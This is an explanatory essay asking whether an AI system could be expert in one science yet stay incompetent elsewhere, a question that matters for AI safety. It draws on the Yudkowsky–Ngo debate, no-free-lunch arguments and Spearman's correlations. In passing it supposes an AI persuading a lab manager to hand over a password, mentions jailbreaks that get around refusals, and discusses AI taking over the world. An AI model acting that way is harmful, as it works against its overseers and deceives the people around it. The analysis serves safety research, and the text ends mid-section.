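# Can an advanced AI be expert in one science and incompetent elsewhere?

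## What would it mean for an AI to be expert in one science and incompetent elsewhere?

Capability specialisation means that an AI system performs at least as well as a skilled professional in one field, such as protein chemistry, and far worse in all others. Plenty of software is already specialised in this way, such as chess programs that cannot write a letter. It is much less clear whether an AI could be this specialised in something as demanding as a science, and whether its weakness elsewhere would last once someone tried to fix it.

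Whether an AI can be expert in only one science matters for safety. To work against the people who run it, an AI system would need skill in several fields, including persuasion and computer security. A system that designed excellent enzymes but had no skill with people or computers would supply medicines with much less of that danger. But if the abilities that make a good chemist also make a good strategist, engineers cannot carry out a plan to build only specialists.

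### How a model gets its abilities

Most current AI systems rest on a model, a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a language model as a function that takes a list of text fragments and returns a score for every fragment in its vocabulary. To train a language model, a program feeds it a stretch of text, compares its guess about the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters so that the right answer would have scored a little higher. The program repeats this trillions of times. Whatever grammar, facts or habits of reasoning help to lower the error tend to end up in the parameters, without engineers writing in chemistry or French or approving each item.

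A general model is an AI model trained on broad data, usually text from many fields, that people can use for many tasks. Building a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments. Developers therefore rarely build a new model for each job. They usually fine-tune an existing one, which means they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as solved chemistry problems. Because fine-tuning starts from the parameters learned in the broad training, a general model fine-tuned on chemistry is still mostly a general model.

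That leaves two ways to build a specialist. A developer can train a model from scratch on a single science, or start from a general model and either keep the unwanted competence out or remove it afterwards.

### Domains and profiles

A domain, here, is a body of tasks that draw on the same knowledge and skills, such as protein chemistry or persuasion. *Domain distance*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), calls two domains separate if it is possible to learn to reason well about one without knowing about the other. Driving blue cars and driving red cars fail this test in the entry's example, because an agent that has learned to drive blue cars needs almost no further learning to drive red ones. The entry measures how close two domains are by how much extra knowledge, learning or redesign a system would need to move from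 one to the other. Researchers disagree about whether a system that designs cars superbly is already close to designing aircraft or proving theorems, and about whether designing cars that well requires most of the knowledge needed to manipulate people.

Par-human here means about as good as a skilled human professional in the domain, but Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, uses the word for performance about as good as most humans. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Those two standards are very low for a science, since the median adult knows almost no protein chemistry, but they are not low for persuasion, which ordinary adults practise every day. A system could fall well short of a professional negotiator and still match most of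 the people it talks to.

A system's capability profile is its level in every domain. Burnell and colleagues propose something similar, a "cognitive profile" that records what percentage of a human sample the system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. For this report, the profile has to cover fields of work instead. A chemist and a swindler use the same memory and reasoning, so two systems with very different professions could have identical profiles by faculty.

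AI systems normally have uneven abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because they can give expert-level answers in mathematics and science but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect this to continue, because AI systems have neither the evolutionary history nor the architecture that gives human abilities their familiar pattern. Capability specialisation, in which a system is expert in one field and weak in all others, is far more extreme than the unevenness of a general model that is strong in many fields and has a few odd gaps.

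Whether a system counts as expert in only one field also depends on how "general-purpose" is defined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. Most readers would call it about as narrow as AI gets. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for the EU AI Act gives a different rule of thumb, under which a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, with an exception for models that lack significant generality. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal site Technology's Legal Edge, reports that the guidelines include weather modelling among their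 examples of what probably falls outside the definition. Regulators presumably use computation and type of output because they are easy to check, but these are substitutes for a profile of a model's abilities across fields, which nobody has measured.

### General is not the same as good

General intelligence is the ability to learn many domains that a system was not built or trained for. It is separate from par-human performance, but people often confuse the two, especially in the phrase "human-level AI". *Relative ability*, from the same encyclopedia, recommends dropping the phrase because it suggests a humanlike balance of skills, and grades machines one domain at a time instead. On its scale, a home computer in 1991 was par-human at chess relative to a strong amateur, and by 2006 the computers always won. The chess programs did not become any more general during those fifteen years.

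Conversely, a system might learn a little of everything and be good at none of it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. So low scores in every domain but one don't prove that a system is narrow. It may be a general learner that has studied only one subject so far, just as a young chemist who knows nothing about contract law may pass the bar exam six years later.

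For this reason, some writers judge generality by learning alone. The If Anyone Builds It page *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* advises, "don't ask how much something knows. Ask how much it learns." In its example, two people are new to a town. Alice memorises her routes to the shop and the office, while Beth studies the map. Alice may well be faster on the memorised routes, and a test confined to them would rank her first. But Alice, unlike Beth, would get lost on the way to a new address. The page also concedes that there is no mature formal theory of generality, only the rough idea of coping with a wider range of environments.

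A "specialised" AI can mean one that stays incompetent outside a single science, or one that can quickly learn whichever specialty is needed. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) recommend the second kind in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans are themselves specialists, shaped by evolution for a small range of tasks (even Magnus Carlsen, they note, is bad at chess by the standard of computers), and that AI should specialise as well. The system they propose can *learn* to exceed humans at anything important, and they would measure it by how fast it picks up new tasks. Because its owner could keep changing its specialty, it is close to the worst case for anyone who wants its incompetence in other fields to last.

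### Four ways of being unable

Suppose that a chemistry system fails to talk a laboratory manager into giving up a password. The failure could have four quite different causes.

The system may lack information about the manager or about what the password opens. A page of notes in its input would fix that within seconds.

The AI may lack the skill. In that case, it writes clumsy messages that fool nobody, even with all the notes. Fixing this takes practice, which for a model usually means fine-tuning on examples.

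The AI may be unable to learn the skill. If it takes in only strings of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, notes and examples won't help because it can't represent a manager or a message. Someone would have to rebuild it. The essay Keep the Future Human describes this sort of system when it defines narrow AI as excelling in its domain but lacking general intelligence or transfer learning, which means carrying over training from one domain to another.

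Or the system may be perfectly able to write the message and refuse, because its developers trained it to turn such requests down.

An AI is specialised only if it lacks facts, skill or the ability to learn outside its field. A refusal changes what the system does, but not its competence. Harding and Sharadin explain why by borrowing a distinction from linguistics between competence, which a system has or lacks, and performance, which varies with circumstances. Models that refuse a request will often comply when a user words it as a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around the refusal. It would be odd to say that the new wording taught the model anything. On their analysis, a model has a capability if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries", and a tester can check whether it is trying. For example, if a model is really adding 23 + 34, its answer should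 change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The tester excludes outputs that fail this check, including refusals, instead of counting them as evidence of inability.

The same check also guards against overestimating a model's ability. A model may answer chemistry questions correctly because the questions and their answers were in its training data. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised one standard test of causal reasoning. Careless testing can therefore make a system look more specialised than it is, by scoring it too high in its own science and too low wherever it refuses to answer.

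Some cases fall between refusal and real incapacity. A developer might add a component that makes a model reason badly about a forbidden subject, so that it fails even when it "tries". *Domain distance* sensibly treats such a component as increasing the distance between two domains by exactly the work needed to find and delete it. We can then estimate that work instead of trying to settle what the model can "really" do.

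### A definition with an effort budget

Cost can go straight into the definition. Write c(d, B) for the highest competence in domain d that anyone can get from the system by spending at most B on raising it. Set the scale so that 1 is the level of a skilled professional and 0 is useless. Let s be the chosen science and t a threshold well below 1. The system is specialised, at budget B, if

- c(s, 0) ≥ 1, and
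- c(d, B) < t for every domain d other than s.

If B = 0, this describes only the system's profile on the day of the test. If B is above zero, the second condition requires competence outside the chosen domain to stay below a set level even after a stated amount of effort to raise it. The rest of this report calls this confinement. Effort covers data, computation and expert labour from any source, as well as any learning the system does by itself while in use.

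An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on B. Let t be 0.5 and one unit of effort be a week of fine-tuning by one engineer on rented computers.

| Domain | B = 0 | B = 5 | B = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein chemistry (the chosen science) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Chemistry of small molecules | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Programming | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Persuasion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

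The system passes on the day of the test because it scores below 0.5 in everything outside protein chemistry, but one engineer could make it fail with five weeks of work. The rise in its small-molecule chemistry score may not concern anyone, and a sensible user of the definition could set a separate, looser threshold for neighbouring sciences, but that exception would not cover programming.

A domain's relearning effort is the effort needed to bring the system up to the threshold in that domain. A system is only as confined as its lowest relearning effort, however high the others are. No specialist stays confined against someone who can afford to train a second system from scratch and attach it to the first. But comparing the relearning effort with the effort of training from scratch can show how much of a head start the specialist provides. If programming reaches 0.5 after 4 units of effort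 in this system and would take 300 in a new one, the chemistry training had already provided nearly everything needed for programming. If persuasion takes 400 units here and 450 from scratch, the system contains almost nothing of use to a manipulator.

Existing rules take little account of this quantity. Under the guidelines explained in the European Commission's FAQ, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on the legal duties of a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. This threshold determines who must file the documents and was not meant to track competence. A change that made the model competent in a whole new field using a hundredth of the original computation would fall below it.

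The definition leaves two choices open. The first is where to draw the boundary of the system. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function and treat everything around it as test conditions, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools. For confinement, the wider boundary is safer, because a protein model that can send questions to a general chatbot is, together with that chatbot, a general system. The second choice is which domains to list. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to list all the goals and environments in which intelligence might show itself, or to weigh them against each other. The definition needs no weights because it never adds scores into a total, but it still needs a list, so "every other domain" in practice means every domain that somebody thought to test.

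### A weak question and a strong one

The weak question is whether any system at all can meet the definition, and the answer is yes. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play checkers, and a modest effort would not have taught it to persuade anyone of anything. AlphaFold is a scientific example if we take the domain to be the prediction of molecular structure. The choice of domain matters because almost any good piece of software is an expert in a domain defined narrowly enough.

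In its strong form, the question is whether a system could do open-ended research in one science while remaining incompetent elsewhere. Such a system would pick problems worth solving, form hypotheses, design experiments, and change its plan when the results make no sense or the equipment breaks. No predetermined list of tasks covers that work, so the system has to learn things its builders did not foresee while remaining unable to learn what they ruled out. People disagree about whether those two demands are compatible. Those impressed by Deep Blue and its successors tend to think that humans just happen to use one general ability for everything, and they expect purpose-built minds to do better with less. Others think the straightforward way to build a human-level scientist is to apply a general learning method to a science, in which case the system could readily learn other domains too.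 One could also hold that a confined researcher is possible but expect engineers to build a general one first.

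## How much do different fields of thought have in common?

People who expect engineers to build a general researcher before they build a confined one usually argue from what the sciences share with other kinds of work. Their case has three premises:

1. Problems that look different on the surface break down into many of the same smaller problems.
2. Training that brings a system to expert level in a science gives it solutions to those smaller problems, and not only a stock of surface patterns.
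3. Those solutions work in other fields at little extra cost.

If all three hold, an expert chemistry system has already learned most of what it needs to program or persuade, whatever its test scores in those fields. The argument fails if any of the three is false. Two fields could overlap heavily, and a system might still learn one of them without learning what they share. Or it might learn the shared part in a form too specific to molecules to be reused.

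Comparing relearning effort with the effort of training from scratch gives a number for the overlap. If R is a specialist's relearning effort in some other field d, and N is the effort that a fresh system needs, then the head start that training in science s gives in field d is

overlap(s → d) = 1 − R/N

In the earlier invented example, the overlap is about 0.99 for programming and 0.11 for persuasion. The direction of the arrow matters because chemistry may give a larger head start in persuasion than persuasion gives in chemistry, or a smaller one. The overlap can also be negative if the old training interferes with the new.

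### Red cars and tic-tac-toe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the red and blue cars mentioned earlier as his example of very high overlap. He brought them up in September 2021, during a long written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Ngo was the more optimistic of the two.

Yudkowsky said that developers could train a system to refuse to drive blue cars, but couldn't make it incapable of driving them just by leaving blue cars out of its training. The patterns it learned for driving red cars would be very close to those needed for blue ones. He thinks many proposals for an AI that does X but not Y fail this way, because their proposers don't see what X and Y have in common.

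He is equally dismissive of the opposite extreme, the plainly false claim that even tic-tac-toe requires an algorithm general enough to do anything a human can. Superhuman Go didn't require general AI either, although some serious people had predicted that it would. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had no information about phones, sleep or people and could not learn about them, so it could not have improved its chances by phoning Lee at night to spoil his sleep.

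We can't use the car comparison to determine where the sciences fall between the two extremes. We know that the skills of driving red and blue cars overlap because drivers have tried both, but nobody has comparable experience with a mind that knows only chemistry.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky argues that real fields overlap a lot by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, yet they can learn a much wider range of skills. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans have neither instinct, but they can learn to do both, and can also design a dam with a honeycomb inside it. Our ancestors gained nothing by being good at astrophysics, so natural selection can't have given the brain a special mechanism for it. Yudkowsky infers that a limited set of changes to the brain helped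 with all of these skills at once, which could only happen if they involve much of the same mental work. He considers this much better evidence than correlations between people's test scores, which only concern differences within one species.

Human evolution is good evidence that one mind can learn many fields, but much weaker evidence about a mind that trains in only one. Natural selection never rewarded proving theorems, so humans had to do it with abilities that had evolved for other purposes, such as making tools and outwitting other people. A machine without that history might learn to prove theorems more directly. The danger from a chemistry system also depends on abilities extending in the opposite direction, from molecules to people.

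Some of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from culture rather than from individual brains. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo attributed part of the gap to a sharp cultural shift, which he did not expect AI training to repeat.

### Hanson's modules

The economist Robin Hanson took the other side in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He pictured a mind as many separate modules, each good at its own kind of task. In his view, a broadly capable AI would come from slowly accumulating modules, and no single powerful method would replace them. Yudkowsky answered that humans can design cars even though they have a visual cortex and a cerebellum but no "Car Design Cortex".

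By 2021 Yudkowsky could also cite GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He argued that Hanson's view implied nothing like GPT-3 should exist, because developers would have to train a system on each domain separately and little would carry over. GPT-3 handled many domains with a simpler architecture than even Yudkowsky had expected. Ngo agreed that this favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson.

GPT-3 is strong evidence against the idea that each field needs its own specially designed machinery. But a single learning method can still produce many separate skills. GPT-3's training text covered a huge range of subjects, so it may have learned each one mostly from the text about that subject and stored the results separately. Similarly, the human brain has no region specialized for car design, and people need years of study to design cars. Hanson's modules could still exist as skills that a general learner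 acquires one by one. Whether an AI can be confined to one science depends on how much learning each additional module requires.

### Do people underestimate the overlap?

Yudkowsky also argues that we underestimate how much different fields overlap, and that we can know this without knowing what they share. An ancient Greek who compared a ship's captain with a smith would have seen almost nothing in common. Someone who knows that the cerebellum helps correct movements in progress can see that steering a ship, hammering iron and fighting with a spear all use it. In the later conversation, he compared this to the hands of a watch, which might seem to move independently until you open the case and find that they share a battery and a timing mechanism.

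The next step uses the rule of probability that your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you expect to hold after learning more. If you put the overlap between two fields at 0.3 but expect a full theory of intelligence to move you to 0.5 on average, you should say 0.5 now. Yudkowsky thinks learning how minds work has tended to reveal shared machinery, so we should raise our estimates before we have the theory.

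Ngo replied that there is also a bias in the other direction, because we tend to lump different human abilities together when we don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed and gave the example that people who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be much too ready to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear.

Ngo later added an example from his own thinking. The rapid rise of humans had made him fairly confident that AI would rise just as abruptly, but he became less confident when he looked into the specifics. His example is about the speed of AI progress, not the overlap between fields, but it is still awkward for anyone who claims to know in advance which way the details will change our views. With a bias on each side, we need measurements to know which is larger.

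### No free lunch

Some critics deny that there could be a general method at all. They often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Let X be a finite set of candidate solutions and Y a finite set of scores. A problem is a function f that gives every candidate in X a score in Y. A search algorithm looks up the scores of candidates one at a time, never looks up the same one twice, and may use the scores it has seen so far to choose the next candidate. Write P(y | f, m, a) for the probability that algorithm a sees the sequence of scores y in its first m lookups on problem f. Then, for any two algorithms a and b and any m and y,

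Σ P(y | f, m, a) = Σ P(y | f, m, b)

where both sums run over every possible function f from X to Y. Averaged over all possible problems, every algorithm does exactly as well as every other, including one that picks candidates at random.

For example, suppose that three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and you want to find a 1 within two tries. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. If you open the left box and then the middle one, you succeed in six of the eight. You also succeed in six if you use a more complicated strategy, such as opening the middle box first and letting its contents decide which box to open next.

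Now suppose you know that the numbers never decrease from left to right, which leaves only 000, 001, 011 and 111. You find a 1 immediately in three of these four cases if you open the right box first, but in only one if you open the left box first.

The theorem gives equal weight to every function, and nearly all functions are patternless lists of scores. The real world is much more like the second set of boxes. The same physical laws hold in every laboratory, similar causes usually have similar effects, and large things consist of smaller ones. A method that exploits such regularities can do well in chemistry, engineering and politics at once. In exchange, it does worse on patternless problems that nobody needs to solve.

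The theorem implies that a successful learner needs assumptions that suit its problems, but it does not show whether the assumptions that suit chemistry also suit persuasion.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who recommend a fast-learning specialist, rely on the theorem when they call true generality infeasible. They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. But this assumes that energy spent on one task doesn't help with the others. If the tasks share subproblems, the same effort serves many of them, and whether they do is the question in dispute.

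### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, one of that paper's authors, had already argued this publicly in December 2025, when he was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him saying on a podcast that human generality is "simply an illusion", because we can only apprehend the problems we can think of. He said we are general across all those problems, but there are many others we can't imagine.

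Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes much of his reply. Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he said the brain's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, much like a Turing machine, the idealised computer that can run any program. LeCun had said that humans "suck" at chess because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. Hassabis found it more remarkable that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

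Goldfeder and colleagues answered in February 2026 that even if brains approximate Turing machines, real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Very little of this bears on whether an AI's expertise can be confined to one field. "Enough time and memory" means unlimited effort, and with unlimited effort no expertise stays confined. LeCun's unimaginable problems don't matter much either, because people worry about AI systems that are good at persuasion and computer security, and humans can imagine the problems in those fields.

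The Decoder reports that LeCun thinks intelligence comes down to predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan. If so, a system that plans experiments well has at least the outline of a method for planning other things, and LeCun accepts more common ground between fields than his contempt for the word "general" suggests.

### A mathematician made of shallow patterns

Even if fields overlap a lot, a system might become expert in one without learning what they share. Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of their first conversation on this possibility, using mathematics as the test case.

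Ngo suggested training an AI to prove theorems, perhaps with another system setting the problems. He thought it could become far better at this than any human without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that humans prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they developed for chipping handaxes and dealing with other humans. He said that if Ngo knew how that reuse works, he would find it more plausible that skill at proofs could spread back to making handaxes and manipulating people.

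But Yudkowsky then conceded that if a machine-readable proof of one hard theorem, such as the abc conjecture in number theory, would immediately save the world, he would see a plausible way to reach safety. People could build a "shallow mind" that memorised masses of proof patterns by practising against itself. It would never abstract as deeply as human mathematicians do, but it would make up the difference with an enormous memory and a very deep search. He wasn't sure that this would work, but nothing in his understanding of intelligence ruled it out. He later added that such a system would need an outer procedure to direct its search, like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, and that this procedure might be powerful enough without any ability to reflect on itself.

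Ngo pointed out that he meant a different system, one that understands mathematics *more* deeply than humans do but perhaps understands only mathematics, or mathematics and a range of other sciences. Yudkowsky's concession doesn't cover such a system. He accepts that an AI could be a narrow mathematician because its understanding might be shallow, while Ngo thinks a deep understanding could also be narrow.

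Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect an AI with deep ability in one field to be capable in others. He argued that hard problems contain many subproblems, and that an easy way to solve them all is with a set of deep patterns that fit together and overlap. Many kinds of search will find such a set before they find a separate solution to each subproblem. This mechanism is plausible in outline but hard to check. Yudkowsky admitted that he had had little luck explaining what the patterns are, and suspected that readers would need to work through exercises he had not yet devised.

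Ngo gave one reason the mechanism might apply more to humans than to machines. A genome can't carry everything the parents learned, so every child has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours people who can learn new things. Yudkowsky accepted this. A neural network has no such bottleneck. Its parameters keep what it learns in training, so it has room for a huge number of separate patterns.

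A large network may still tend toward compact solutions, because more versions of the network contain them. For example, a network with ten on/off settings might have two ways of solving its training problems. The compact solution fixes four settings and leaves six free, so 2^6 = 64 versions of the network contain it. The sprawling one fixes eight and leaves two free, so only 2^2 = 4 versions contain it. A blind search would find the compact solution sixteen times as often. Real training isn't blind, but compact solutions probably keep some of this advantage.

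Compactness only favors capturing what the training problems have in common, though. If they all concern molecules, the most compact solution can deal only with molecules. To conclude from this argument that training would produce a dangerous planner, one would have to show that the simplest way to master chemistry is a method for mastering anything. Neither man showed whether it is.

### From proofs to science

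Yudkowsky expects science to require more depth than proofs do. In the later conversation, he described research as a mixture of shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, all of which are needed before anything works. His examples of deep steps included throwing away the generalisations behind your earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. AlphaFold does very little of this. He said it lacks both the concepts that new nanotechnology would require and the machinery to invent or use them.

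Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find increasingly clever ways to get work out of narrow systems. If they ran short of simulations, for instance, they could train another narrow system to help produce them. Yudkowsky thought this was circular, because if you have too few real samples to train your system, you also have too few to train a second system to make more.

He acknowledged that he might be wrong, and that there might be a way to be a skilled scientist by thinking "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour". He could not absolutely rule it out, but he would be very surprised if this were true.

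Ngo and Yudkowsky both expected mathematics to be shallower than science. Ngo predicted that it would resemble Go, and Yudkowsky had the same sense, although he noted that machines had mastered Go but not mathematics. AI has since begun to master mathematics too, but largely through general models rather than anything like Ngo's pure mathematician. This fits Yudkowsky's repeated point that he was more concerned with what developers will build first than with what is possible. It doesn't show that learning mathematics brings other abilities, because those models were also trained on text about nearly everything else.

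### Einstein-level science

The two also disagreed about how capable a system could become in science before it gained other abilities. Yudkowsky usually regards the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein as small, but he thought it mattered here. He guessed that if developers trained a system exclusively on domains like mathematics and it reached the general level of a village idiot, they could get some useful output from it without destroying the world. He was more worried about a system at the Einstein level.

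Ngo argued that evolution has done very little to fit human brains for science and a good deal to fit them for gaining power. It should therefore be significantly easier to build an AI that is Einstein-level at science than one that is Einstein-level at taking over the world. Yudkowsky accepted that this was literally true in a broad sense, but objected that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far they can push the first without getting the other.

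Ngo's position doesn't require a narrow AI. His AI scientist could have what economists call a strong comparative advantage in science. It might be able to learn strategy and persuasion but still be far better at physics, because nobody had trained it in the other two.

Ngo gave an example of how a gap in training might become a gap in ability. An agent trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days could be excellent at finding patterns in the data but forget what it was doing if left running for a month, because its training never rewarded long-term memory. A chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods, and Ngo thought a mathematician needs them much less.

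Yudkowsky countered with Transformer-XL, a language model design. As he remembered it, the model had trained with an attention window of about 380 text fragments and then worked with about 4,000. Ngo said that a tenfold stretch didn't surprise him. A similar stretch would take an agent from two-day experiments to nearly three weeks of steady work. So a limit that exists only because nobody trained past it may be fairly easy to exceed, and Ngo's forgetful scientist is less reassuring than it first appears.

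In the later conversation, Ngo supported his view by arguing that even people at the tenth percentile of intelligence are general learners, yet they contribute almost nothing to research. He expected narrow AI to become better at research than they are, and thought it would be an odd coincidence if the limit of narrow methods then fell in the small gap between them and good scientists. Yudkowsky replied that the limit probably lies below both groups. His general point about people like John von Neumann was that the abilities needed to invent aqueducts already generalise enormously. Ngo answered that domain-specific instincts and rules of thumb get you a long way, and that evolution could produce someone who beats von Neumann at soccer, art or music without making that person smarter in general. They did not settle whether doing science is more like inventing aqueducts or playing soccer.

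### The machinery for every science

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, uses a definition of AGI that links the sciences. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he writes about "STEM-level AGI" (STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics). His follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, defines this as an AI with "the basic mental machinery" for human-level reasoning about all the hard sciences.

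Bensinger allows that an AI with this machinery might still be bad at physics, as many smart people are, because it lacks the knowledge.

He suspects a narrow system could in principle do all the scientific work humans do in one hard science. But he very strongly expects people to build general reasoners that can do it before they figure out how to build the narrow kind. One of his reasons is that the physical world, unlike a Go board, is too complex to simulate in full, so a scientist has to choose what to model coarsely, model finely or ignore. The problems are so varied that the rules of thumb for making these choices have to be very general, whereas AlphaGo's rules for directing its search could all be about Go.

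This argument supports a link between chemistry and physics better than one between chemistry and persuasion. Bensinger's definition covers only the hard sciences, though he also expects competence outside them. Knowing how much detail to use in a model of a cell membrane may not help anyone judge whether a laboratory manager is getting suspicious, so an AI could have every ability in his definition and still be very bad at lying.

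Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, takes a stronger position and treats generality as all or nothing. In his view, a mind either has a procedure for making sense of unfamiliar situations, which works on any subject, or has only a collection of special-purpose tricks. If he is right, any system that can do original research in one science already has the whole procedure and needs only information and practice to move into other fields.

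Bensinger's own examples suggest that generality comes in degrees rather than all at once. He says that human brains aren't perfectly general, and that AlphaZero, which learned several games, is more general than AlphaGo. Even if Ruthenis is right that generality comes all at once, the necessary information and practice might be hard to get. All humans have the general procedure, if anything does, yet most of them could not become good negotiators in a month.

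### The case for specialists

Engineers may have reason to keep fields separate. Goldfeder and colleagues point to "negative transfer", in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another. This can happen when two tasks compete for the same parameters or require conflicting changes to them. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would ever match a protein specialist at proteins, unless it divided itself into specialised parts. Some large models already do something like this by sending each query to a subset of their parameters.

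They also deny any conflict with the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They argue that even if developers need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein system, the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

This may well be right about peak performance. But negative transfer is the loss in a system's main field when it also trains in another, while whether the system stays confined to one field depends on how hard it is to add the other. A protein specialist might get slightly worse at proteins after a week of training in persuasion, and its new owner might not care about that loss.

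The paper also recommends building specialists on a broad base. Goldfeder and colleagues write that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires being able to learn generic knowledge, and they hope to achieve this through self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data. A specialist with such a base would have the shared solutions that make a second specialty easy to learn.

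### How to measure the overlap

Yudkowsky and Bensinger both allow that an AI expert in only one science is possible in principle. Yudkowsky says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, one could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. No experiment could count against such a possibility, and none will settle whether humans should be called generally intelligent. But all three premises are empirical claims about what today's training methods produce.

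To measure the overlap, researchers could train one system from scratch on chemistry alone, then record how much effort it takes to bring it up to the threshold in programming and in persuasion. They would repeat the measurement with an untrained system and with one trained on an equal amount of unrelated but orderly data, such as chess games. If the chess system learned persuasion as quickly as the chemistry system, the chemistry system's head start over the untrained one would have come from training on orderly data rather than from chemistry. A general model can't replace the chemistry system because it has already seen material on every field in the test.

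Ngo and Yudkowsky roughly agreed that one could test the depth of a system's learning by giving it problems slightly outside its training data and seeing if it fails. Yudkowsky wanted to illustrate shallow learning with a model that can multiply 27 by 18 but can't find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18. He admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown those two skills to be close together. A chemistry test might use classes of reaction that the developers had kept out of the training data.

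Agreeing on what counts as doing science is harder. Ngo asked about a future model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said a model could do this by repeating points it had read, without being able to do science. Ngo also noticed that Yudkowsky thought so little of peer review that even well-reviewed papers by a narrow AI might not have changed his mind. New predictions that laboratories then confirm would be harder for either side to dismiss.

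The researchers should repeat these measurements as the system gets better at chemistry. If Yudkowsky is right, its head start in other fields should grow once it is better at chemistry than shallow patterns alone could make it. On Ngo's view, even a superb chemist could still need a lot of training to learn persuasion if its earlier training never rewarded it. Both would expect a small overlap between fields in a mediocre system, so finding one would be weak evidence that the overlap will stay reassuringly small in an excellent system.

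## Do abilities rise and fall together in people and in AI models?

Training a system on chemistry alone and then teaching it persuasion would directly measure how much the two abilities overlap. Researchers have far more indirect evidence, from the scores of many people or AI models on many different tests. If those who do best on one test tend to do best on the rest, perhaps the abilities can't be separated.

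### The general factor in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations between the school subjects of 33 boys at a preparatory school. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 when a high score on one goes with no particular score on the other. Four of his subjects gave these figures:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Row total |
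|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 1 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 3.31 |
| French | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3.17 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.64 | 3.09 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1 | 3.01 |

The correlation of 0.67 between French and English marks means that the two subjects share about 45% of their variance (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), because the shared proportion is the square of the correlation. Some popular accounts mistakenly give 67% because they don't square it.

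A general factor is a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. You can calculate a crude one by hand by putting all four subjects on the same scale and adding up each boy's scores. Each subject's correlation with this overall score is its row total divided by the square root of the sum of the whole correlation table, which is √12.58, or 3.55. That gives 0.93 for Classics, 0.89 for French, 0.87 for English and 0.85 for maths. The average of the squares of these four numbers is 0.79, so the overall score accounts for 79% of the variance. Four unrelated subjects would have given 25%, because each is a quarter of the total.

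Principal component analysis, the standard method, does the same thing with adjustable weights. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variance, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. With Spearman's table, the best weights are nearly equal, and the first component still accounts for 79% of the variance.

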